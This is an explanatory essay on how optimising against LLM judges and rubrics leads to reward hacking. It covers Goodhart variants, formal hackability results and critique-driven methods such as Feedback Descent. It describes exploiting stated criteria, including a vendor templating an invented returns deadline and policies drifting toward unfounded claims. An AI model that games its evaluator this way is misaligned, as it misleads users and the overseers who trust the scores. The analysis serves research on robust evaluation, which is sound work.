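# When a model's critique becomes the objective: stated evaluation criteria as attack surfaces

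## What does a judge reveal when it explains its verdict?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce far more text than people can read and grade. A program can check some of this output, such as whether code passes its tests, but no such program exists for an essay, a medical answer or a reply to a customer. Developers therefore hand much of the grading to a second language model, a *judge* (also called a "grader", "verifier" or "evaluator"), which scores an output or ranks it against another. A judge follows instructions about what to look for and often gives reasons for its score. Both the instructions and the reasons can be used to improve the work, or to raise its score without improving it.

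Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), a team at Amazon, give a small example in *PReMISE*, their audit of judges. A shop accepts returns of electronics within 30 days. A customer asks how long she has, and a chatbot answers, fluently and politely, that she has 60 days. A judge told to reward answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" may well give that answer a high score.

"Helpful", "factual" and "clear" are *criteria*, properties that the judge checks an output for. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually with weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the practice, lists four expectations for a rubric: its criteria should be put into words, organised, split into independent units, and checkable by different assessors with the same result. The shop's rubric does poorly on the last of these because it doesn't specify what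 to check "factual" against. "States the 30-day limit for electronics" would do better. Chen and colleagues call a yes-or-no item like that *atomic*.

A *critique* is the judge's written account of what is good or bad in one output. For the 60-day answer, it might read, "The answer is friendly and gives the customer a definite deadline. It could also tell her to bring the receipt."

The shop wants the customer to learn the right deadline and get her money back. How well an answer achieves this is its *true quality*, which nobody can measure directly, though a manager can estimate it by reviewing a sample of replies. The judge's score is a *proxy reward*, the number that people or programs try to raise in place of true quality. The two differ on the 60-day answer. One such mismatch is just a measurement error, but the problem gets worse with an *optimiser*, meaning anything that changes outputs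 to raise the score, because it keeps more of whatever scores well, including the errors. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the proxy reward climbs while true quality stalls or falls.

Roy and colleagues attribute the fault to the combination of judge and rubric. They write the evaluator as $M_{J,r}(p,x) = J(p,x;r)$, where $J$ is the judge model, $r$ the rubric, $p$ the customer's question and $x$ the reply. Changing $r$ changes the evaluator, even if $J$ stays the same, so the judge that passes the 60-day answer under the vague rubric may well fail it under the atomic one. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a similarly vague rubric outside retail, for a broad question about the NASDAQ stock market. That rubric was written from a single point of view, and it rewarded answers for covering the task superficially and missed claims that nobody could verify.

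### Where critique-driven improvement came from

Critiques began as a defence against this sort of failure. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI worried that a model might learn to give answers that look good to a careless human reader but have systematic flaws. They trained models to write critiques that would help people notice those flaws, and human labellers with access to the critiques found about 50% more faults in summaries. But a model could also use the same critiques to revise its answers. In one example, a model described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, the critique identified it as a video game, and the revised summary named Minecraft.

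Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, built on that second use and gave the model written principles to work from. In their example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model complies. The researchers then ask it to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. Asked to rewrite the answer, it advises against the plan. The researchers repeated this cycle with principles drawn at random from a list, then trained a model on the final revisions. In a second stage, a model picked the better of two answers according to a principle, and its choices shaped the reward for further training. For harmlessness, about ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels usually needed, but people still supplied the labels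 for helpfulness.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no training. One model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it, for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and comments kept in its context. Madaan and colleagues prompted the model for feedback that was "actionable", meaning it proposed a concrete change, and "specific", meaning it identified the words to change. When a program added up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the model identified the loop as the problem and supplied the formula N(N+1)/2. Across seven tasks, the method scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than a single attempt.

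Criteria then moved further into training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, identify an intermediate step in 2024, when Mu and colleagues used written rules directly as a reward for safe behaviour. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, from the company Scale AI, applied the idea to medicine and science. In their method, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, a judge checks answers against them, and the resulting score guides the training. The work appeared at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Shan and Shao's main table lists nineteen methods, most dated 2026, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds another. Chen and colleagues report that in the newest systems, models write and revise the rubrics themselves as they train.

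### Why designers state their criteria

A designer could have the judge return only a number and keep everything else private. Bai and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would remove the judge's criteria, since whoever deploys a general AI system has to choose some principles to govern it, "even if they remain hidden or implicit". The judge would still apply its criteria, but people couldn't read them.

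Written criteria also make verdicts more consistent. Chen and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues in which people who shared a rubric agreed with each other significantly more. Gunjal and colleagues tested model judges on pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. The benefit depends on the quality of the rubric, however. Chen and colleagues also report a test in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

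Stated criteria also make auditing easier. Bai and colleagues observe that publishing tens of thousands of preference labels reveals little about what a model's training aimed at, since no one can take in their combined effect. An auditor can read a list of ten principles and object to a particular one. Someone who wants to contest a verdict likewise needs to know the reasons for it. If a college uses a judge to screen application essays, an applicant who learns only that she got 4 out of 10 has nothing to argue with. If she also learns that she lost marks for "depth", she can point to the paragraph that the judge misread, and she can write a better essay next time.

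### Four ways for criteria to get out

The most direct way to learn a judge's criteria is to read a published rubric. Benchmark designers release their rubrics so that others can repeat the test. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench. AI companies also publish specifications and constitutions that describe how their models ought to behave, and Roy and colleagues count these as rubrics that can be reused across any number of questions. Shan and Shao take a similar view, treating a constitution and the rubric for a single question as the same kind of object, except that the constitution is fixed before anybody has seen the question and the rubric after. A reader of a published rubric gets the whole list before submitting anything and can also see what it lacks. The shop's rubric, for example, has no item that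 compares the deadline in the reply with the shop's own rule.

A critique covers only one output, but it shows how the judge applies the rubric's wording. This judge praised a definite deadline under a rubric that asks for "helpful" replies, so it evidently counts definiteness as helpful, though the rubric never mentions it. The praise also suggests that the judge didn't compare the reply with the returns rule, because it probably wouldn't have praised 60 days if it had.

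A breakdown of scores by criterion shows where a reply lost marks, even though it contains no prose. In Roy and colleagues' notation, a rubric of $K$ criteria turns a reply into a row of $K$ numbers, each from 0 to 10. If the chatbot gets 9 for helpfulness, 4 for factuality and 9 for clarity, anybody can see from the row that it lost most of its marks on factuality, which they couldn't tell from the average of 7.3. Someone who changes one thing at a time can also see which score changes.

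Repeated verdicts reveal criteria even when the designer publishes and explains nothing. Roy and colleagues reconstruct rubrics from 1,000 pairs of answers at a time, knowing only which answer in each pair people preferred. For each pair, a language model lists 5 to 15 ways the answers differ and scores both on each. A second procedure merges the duplicates. One run reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 20. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method by Findeis and colleagues, compresses preferences into far fewer principles, averaging less than three in Roy and colleagues' runs.

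Judges given the reconstructed criteria predicted the winner in fresh pairs 67.5% of the time with the very short lists and 68.6% with Roy and colleagues' best list of twenty, compared with 50% by chance. The margin over chance overstates how much the lists help, because a capable judge gets many of those pairs right without one. The procedure needs only a record of which answer won, so it would work on a judge's verdicts too. The criteria of a judge that applies one fixed text every time should be easier to reconstruct than those of a crowd of people with different tastes, though this is a guess.

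### Three optimisers and one sentence

A model revising its own draft usually sees nearly everything about how the draft is judged. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied such a model using college application essays, with the same language model as author and judge. Both roles had the rubric, which covered depth, details, style, and conventions of grammar and punctuation. The author also received written feedback and scores before each of five rewrites. The model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) never changed, but Pan and colleagues argue that reward hacking can still occur because each rewrite adjusts the essay to an imperfect stand-in for human readers.

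A training algorithm, by contrast, works from the judge's scores without reading anything. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the model being trained, called the *policy*, wrote 16 answers to each question. A judge scored each answer, and the algorithm adjusted the policy's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Over about 20,000 questions in each subject, this process can reinforce patterns in the verdicts that nobody has put into words. Some methods also let the policy read the criteria. Chen and colleagues describe RuscaRL, which puts the rubric into the policy's instructions early in training and then gradually withdraws it. The judge whose scores are used in training is the *training judge*. To find out whether the policy has improved at the task or only at satisfying that judge, researchers need a *reference judge*, a stronger or independent model (or a panel) whose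 scores aren't used in training.

The outsider is a person or company with something to gain from the verdict, such as a job applicant, a researcher whose paper is under review, or a firm that sells the shop its chatbot and earns a bonus when the scores are high. Outsiders see what the designer publishes and whatever comes back with their own submissions. They want a good verdict, and some know that the work behind it is poor. To them, the criteria are an *attack surface*, a security term for the parts of a system that an adversary can observe or influence to get a result its owner does not want. Chen and colleagues apply the term to rubrics mostly because somebody might tamper with the wording, but an outsider can also exploit the criteria just by reading them. Roy and colleagues, whose audit pits an attacker model against each criterion, remark that specific criteria give it "a precise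 target".

A judge might write in its critique, "The reply should give the customer an exact deadline." A revising model with access to the returns rule can look up the deadline and write "30 days", which helps the customer. Without the rule, it can satisfy the critique by making up a number. In training, replies with a definite number will outscore replies that admit uncertainty, so the policy drifts towards giving definite numbers whether or not it has grounds for them. The chatbot firm can put "60 days" into every template, because the judge does not check the number and a generous deadline sounds helpful.

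The sentence is the same in all these cases, and it was good advice. It improves answers when looking up the rule is the easiest way to comply, but it shows how to fool the judge when inventing a number is easier and scores as well. Intent matters less here than one might expect. The firm means to deceive and the training algorithm has no intentions, but in both cases the customer who relies on the answer tries to return her headphones on day 45 and is refused.

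The shop could narrow the criterion to "states the 30-day limit for electronics". A reply that gives only the invented deadline would then fail. But every optimiser could also learn from the criterion that mentioning the 30-day limit earns the mark. A reply could mention it and still add an unfounded claim that the shop makes exceptions for regular customers.

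## Why does a criterion stop tracking quality once it is pursued?

A criterion such as "states the 30-day limit" can be a useful sign of a good reply before anyone optimises for it. A chatbot that mentions the limit has probably consulted the returns rule, so it probably got the rest right too. But optimising for the criterion can produce replies that mention the limit even though the chatbot hasn't consulted the rule, and the shop's manager can then infer little about the rest of a reply from its mark on this criterion.

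The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know *Goodhart's law* in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which vary considerably in how much harm they do.

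*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a judge misreads some replies at random, the top of its ranking will contain lucky replies as well as good ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the shortfall when quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. With errors that average zero and a mean quality of $\mu$,

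$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the judge's errors vary as much as quality does, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild, because quality still rises with the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct for. Anyone who knows how noisy the judge is can discount its high scores.

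*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike those on which the criterion was shown to work. Among replies of 50 to 100 words, the more detailed ones may well be better, so a criterion for detail works, but in a 2,000-word reply the customer can't find the deadline. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

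In *causal* Goodhart, the criterion and quality go together only because something else causes both. Staff who look up an order tend to quote its number and give the right answer. If the rubric requires an order number, the chatbot can quote one without looking up anything else.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own goals, such as the chatbot firm with "60 days" in every template. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version that involves an incentive a "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

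Several of these can affect the same reply, so it helps to describe the score without having to separate them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus a bias term $B$ plus random noise. $B$ represents the judge's systematic preferences, such as a preference for long answers or flattery. Reward hacking is then a rise in the average of $B$ with no rise in true quality. The noise largely averages out over thousands of replies, but a training algorithm can keep gaining reward from $B$.

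### Is any imperfect proxy safe to pursue?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, wanted to know when raising a proxy could never make things worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of available policies, if the set contains any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

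$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

An optimiser could move from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ and gain on the proxy while losing on what matters. Under the shop's original rubric, $\pi'$ could probably be a curt chatbot that gives the right deadline, and $\pi$ a charming one that gives the wrong deadline.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any plan that gains a point on it can lose at most one point in the kitchen. Ignoring differences in value between rooms can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3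 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone.

The safe cases depend on the robot picking a fixed list of rooms. If it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy can favor a worse robot. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten on average, scores an average of 0.1 on the attic-and-bedroom proxy. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, but does so every day, scores 0, even though it does ten times as much cleaning for the owner.

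Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose the available policies include an *open set*, which roughly means that an optimiser can nudge all the probabilities a little in any direction. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help, because they contain an open set too.

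For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues find that a non-trivial, unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of that theorem. If one plots how often each policy takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in order along the line, in reverse order or all equal, so no such proxy exists.

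The bleaker theorem may not strictly apply to a language model, even though the model works with probabilities. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts to assign probabilities to, so training can reach only a thin slice of all policies. Skalse and colleagues show with two small examples that the theorem's conclusion can hold or fail for sets without an open subset. They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", which seems to me the right default assumption about rubrics too.

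The definition is also strict, arguably too strict by their own account. It counts any reversed pair, however small the loss and however unlikely an optimiser is to find it, so a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser test used by Laidlaw and colleagues. The test applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By that test, the shop's rubric fails only if the optimised chatbot ends up worse than the original.

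### What happens to the things a rubric leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how a chatbot could fail even that looser test. In its model, a person always wants more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum value. A machine is given a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and it increases that proxy step by step as far as possible.

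They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the process would not have settled, because the machine could score higher by giving up a little of that attribute and spending the freed resources on one that the proxy counts.

Suppose a chatbot has 9 units of effort to divide among clarity ($a$), courtesy ($b$) and checking the returns rule ($c$). Quality is $\sqrt a + \sqrt b + \sqrt c$, so each kind of effort improves it, with diminishing returns. The rubric scores only $\sqrt a + \sqrt b$. The chatbot starts at (1, 1, 7), careful but curt, and the optimiser raises $a$ and $b$ together by taking effort from $c$.

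| Clarity $a$ | Courtesy $b$ | Checking $c$ | Rubric score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

Quality peaks at (3, 3, 3) and ends below where it started, while the rubric score rises throughout. About two thirds of the score's total rise comes before quality peaks. Anyone who checks the chatbot during that period will correctly conclude that the rubric is working.

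The peak comes where it does because of what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *sensitivity*, the gain in quality per unit of resource spent on an attribute. At the start, slightly more clarity or courtesy raises quality at a rate of 0.5 per unit of effort, while slightly less checking lowers it at a rate of only 0.19. At (3, 3, 3) all the rates are 0.29, and beyond that point the trade lowers quality. Their third theorem generalises the early gains by showing that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves true utility near the starting point, provided the machine doesn't waste resources. So this rubric helps the careful, curt chatbot for a while, but it would immediately harm a chatbot that started at (3, 3, 3).

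In this example the damage is limited, because quality ends at 4.24. Another of their theorems gives the conditions for unlimited damage. Roughly, changing the state of the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the minimum value of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Diminishing returns are the typical way to meet the first condition. If quality contained $\log c$ instead of $\sqrt c$, it would fall without limit as checking approached zero.

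The result depends on a real trade-off, which a language model may not always face, because a reply has no fixed stock of effort to divide. Training might improve clarity and checking together, or looking up the rule might be the easiest way to write a clear reply, in which case $c$ would rise without any criterion for it. But reply length is limited, and so is what a model can learn from a given amount of training, and some trade-offs do appear in practice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in completeness alongside declines in factual correctness.

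### How far can optimisation go before it hurts?

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. They used *reward models*, which are trained on comparisons between answers and output only a number. Human labels for the whole experiment would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the humans and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

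They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The other way was reinforcement learning, the kind of training that Gunjal and colleagues used. To compare the policy before and after, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

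$Q$ is the starting policy, $P$ is the optimised one, and the logarithm is natural. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is 0. If the starting chatbot names a definite deadline in half its replies and the optimised one does so in 90%, that change alone contributes $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. For best-of-n, the divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it grows slowly even when $n$ grows fast.

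With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and a gold score of 0 for the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and between proxies. In both curves, $\alpha$ produces the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. The slope of the best-of-n curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a gold score of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. At twice that distance, all the gains are lost. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and bends down more gradually.

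If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ (values chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from the experiments), the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. Reaching that peak takes about 148 answers per question. The gold score falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to 0.66 with 60,000. At $d = 4$, the policy would be no better than it was at the start.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Perhaps surprisingly, larger policies didn't over-optimise sooner, although the study compared only two sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so a given divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

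Gao and colleagues connect $\alpha$ with regressional Goodhart, which only slows the gains, and attribute most of $\beta$ to the extremal kind. They didn't expect to see the adversarial kind, because their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

These results date from 2022 and come from GPT-3-type models in one main setting, with a model in place of people. Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formulas. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the premise that the gold reward first grows with the square root of the KL divergence and later declines, and studies how the turning point depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in rubric judges and trained a small model using those judges' scores as the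 reward. In six of eight settings, the proxy reward kept climbing while a judge without the planted bias gave flat or falling scores. In the other two, the model never picked up the bias. Mahmoud and colleagues found that exploitation of a weak judge grew similarly for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, consistent with the earlier finding on policy size.

The main revision concerns the explanation, and it comes from work on rare, extreme errors.

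### When optimisation stays harmless

The simplest protection is to stop early. With the illustrative numbers above, picking the best of 20 answers gives a gold score of 0.92, compared with 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies or controlling the optimisation, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists proposals to limit optimisation power going back to 2016. It is hard to tell where to stop because the proxy score keeps rising past that point.

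Many developers subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. They also estimate the gain from splitting one long run into $k$ shorter ones, with fresh labels and a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. This recovers some of the extremal losses but not the regressional ones.

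Whether a small divergence from the starting policy is safe depends on how often the judge makes enormous mistakes. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, as in a power law but not a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy can score as high as you like on average while staying as close as you like to the starting policy.

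Suppose ordinary replies score around 0, but one in a million hits a glitch in the judge and scores above 100. A policy that produces such replies one time in a hundred raises its average score by about 1 or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Suppose one reply in a trillion scores above 10,000. Producing those one time in 10,000 raises the average just as much, with a divergence below 0.002. In both cases, customers gain nothing, because nearly all the replies are the same as before and the rest are glitches. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, producing scores above 100 one time in a hundred would take a divergence of about 50.

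In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang find only a weak form of the law when the measure's errors follow a bell curve. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. They also tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found scores consistent with light ones. A search for high-scoring text found little. Using the best result in 1% of replies would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't exclude rare glitches.

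If reward models have light tails, the drop in quality that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make an answer worse. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models. They show how much independence matters with a counterexample in which a judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large, unbiased, normally distributed errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large errors in their favor, and more selection makes this more certain. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) attempts a formal account that doesn't assume independence.

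Rubrics usually avoid the heavy-tail problem because their scores are capped. On a scale from 0 to 10, a glitch can't produce a score of 10,000, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But a cap doesn't protect attributes that the rubric omits. In the worked case, the rubric score can never exceed 4.24, yet pursuing it still eliminates all the checking.

The remaining factor is what the rubric covers. If it scored all three kinds of effort, the optimiser would stop at (3, 3, 3). If it can't cover everything, Skalse and colleagues suggest from their cleaning robot example that omissions are tolerable when together they matter less than any single thing the proxy includes. By that standard, a shop could leave out the greeting but not the deadline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider freezing the omitted attributes, which stops them from getting worse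 but can also prevent any overall improvement. With checking fixed at 7, the chatbot has only 2 units left for clarity and courtesy, and an even split is already the best use of them. They also consider revising the proxy as sensitivities change, which works in their model if the person steps in often enough and knows which attributes now matter most.

That knowledge is hard to get in advance. A manager who reads replies from the (1, 1, 7) chatbot will complain about the tone, because the deadlines are all correct. She will write criteria for clarity and courtesy, and she won't think to write one for checking the rule until the chatbot has stopped checking it.

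## Why does a written critique help an optimiser more than a score does?

An optimiser learns about the judge from the feedback it gets, so the kind of feedback affects how fast the optimiser can raise the score. Suppose a firm that sells a chatbot to a shop submits a reply, gets feedback, and may then submit a new version. The judge could return a preference between the two versions, a score, or a critique.

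One *bit* is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A preference conveys at most 1 bit. A score from 1 to 10 conveys at most $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits, and usually less, because a judge that gives nearly every reply a 7 or an 8 conveys only about 1 bit. Three separate scores from 0 to 10, one for each of the shop's criteria, convey at most 10.4 bits. If each word of a 60-word critique contributed 5 bits, a round number for illustration, the critique would convey 300 bits.

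These are upper limits, and the information may be useless. As a best case, suppose a reply has 20 features that the firm can switch on or off, such as an apology or an order number. Only one combination meets the judge's criteria, and the firm doesn't know which. There are $2^{20}$ combinations, or 1,048,576, so finding the right one takes 20 bits of information.

If the judge returns only "pass" or "fail", and passes only the exact combination, the firm may have to try every combination. Each failure rules out just one, so the first verdict conveys about 0.00002 bits on average, far below the one-bit maximum for a pass/fail verdict. If the judge returns the number of correct features, the firm can change one feature at a time and keep the changes that raise the total, which takes about 20 trials. If the judge returns a critique that lists every wrong feature, the firm needs one revision.

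Real replies are messier, because features interact and judges are inconsistent. A training algorithm can also make up for how little information each score carries by collecting many scores. With 16 answers to each of 20,000 questions, as in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, one pass through the data produces 320,000 scores. At no more than 3.3 bits each, they can carry about a million bits in total. Critiques therefore matter most to an optimiser that gets few verdicts, such as a job applicant who can resubmit once. Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *TextBO*, describe the same shortage of verdicts in advertising, where a model can write a new advert in minutes but only a survey or a field test shows whether it works.

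### How Feedback Descent uses a critique

In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) built a method around the extra information in text. In one of their tasks, a language model draws a unicorn in SVG, a code for describing images. Its first drawing, based only on the task description, becomes the current best. In each round, the model receives the current best and all the comments so far, then writes a new candidate. A judge picks the better of the two drawings and comments on why it is better and what to improve, such as "make sure the legs are connected to the body".

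The comment is added to the history whichever drawing wins, and it influences what the model tries next. The candidate replaces the current best only if the judge prefers it. The model's weights never change. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds, or after several rounds in a row without improvement.

Researchers call a comment that proposes a direction for editing a *textual gradient*, after gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. A gradient is the direction in which a function rises most steeply. An optimiser given the gradient can step straight uphill, while one given only scores has to try different points to find out which way is up. In Kang and Yoganarasimhan's example, an image generator's prompt describes a plain photo of a plant-based burger on a white plate. A critic model suggests making the burger look delicious and showing people enjoying it at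 a barbecue, and the next prompt includes grill marks and a party of friends. Their method generates several such edits, uses the critic to predict which will do best, and repeats this a few times before running one real evaluation.

Lee and colleagues prove a convergence result for an idealised version of their method. They replace the text with a point $z$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, and the judge's preferences with a smooth function $r(z)$ whose highest value is $r(z^\star)$. They assume that the critique points along the gradient on average, with strength $\alpha$ and relative noise $\sigma^2$. With a suitable step size, each round then shrinks the expected distance from the best score:

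$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(z^\star)-r(z_{t+1})\big] \le \left(1-\frac{\mu\,\alpha^2}{L(\alpha^2+\sigma^2)}\right)\big[r(z^\star)-r(z_t)\big].$$

$L$ limits how sharply the slope can change. $\mu$ guarantees that the slope stays steep while the score is far from its maximum, so the optimiser can't get stuck on a minor peak. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. If $L/\mu = 10$ and every critique gives the exact gradient, the remaining distance to the maximum score shrinks by 10% per round and halves in about 7 rounds.

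But the number of dimensions matters again if each critique covers only part of the problem. If each critique reveals one randomly chosen coordinate out of 20, the noise term $\sigma^2$ is 19, the distance shrinks by 0.5% per round, and halving it takes about 140 rounds. A comment on the unicorn's legs is closer to this case than to a full gradient.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues show that if an optimiser samples $N$ points at random and keeps the best, the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to $N^{-2/d}$. In 20 dimensions ($d = 20$), halving that distance takes about a thousand times as many samples. This comparison is harsh on scores because it assumes blind search. An optimiser that changes one feature at a time and watches the score does much better, as in the 20-trial case.

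The assumptions are also far from actual text, which has no smooth slope. Lee and colleagues offer the result as motivation, not as a guarantee for text. More importantly for reward hacking, the proof works for any smooth $r$ of the right shape. If a judge writes the critiques, they presumably point towards a higher score from that judge. Following a good textual gradient then increases both true quality and the judge's bias $B$.

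### How much of the gain comes from the text?

Lee and colleagues tested the method on prompts for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a model's weights using scalar rewards, and with two methods that change only the prompt. MIPROv2 chooses instructions and examples by their scores, while GEPA has a model reflect on its failures in words. The tasks came from four benchmarks. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several documents, and HoVer requires finding evidence for claims. IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions, and PUPA tests whether it protects private information when it delegates work.

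| Method | HotpotQA | HoVer | IFBench | PUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 42.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 80.8 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 86.7 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 47.3 | 36.2 | 81.6 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 52.3 | 38.6 | 91.9 |
| Feedback Descent | 60.0 | 60.0 | 38.8 | 90.9 |

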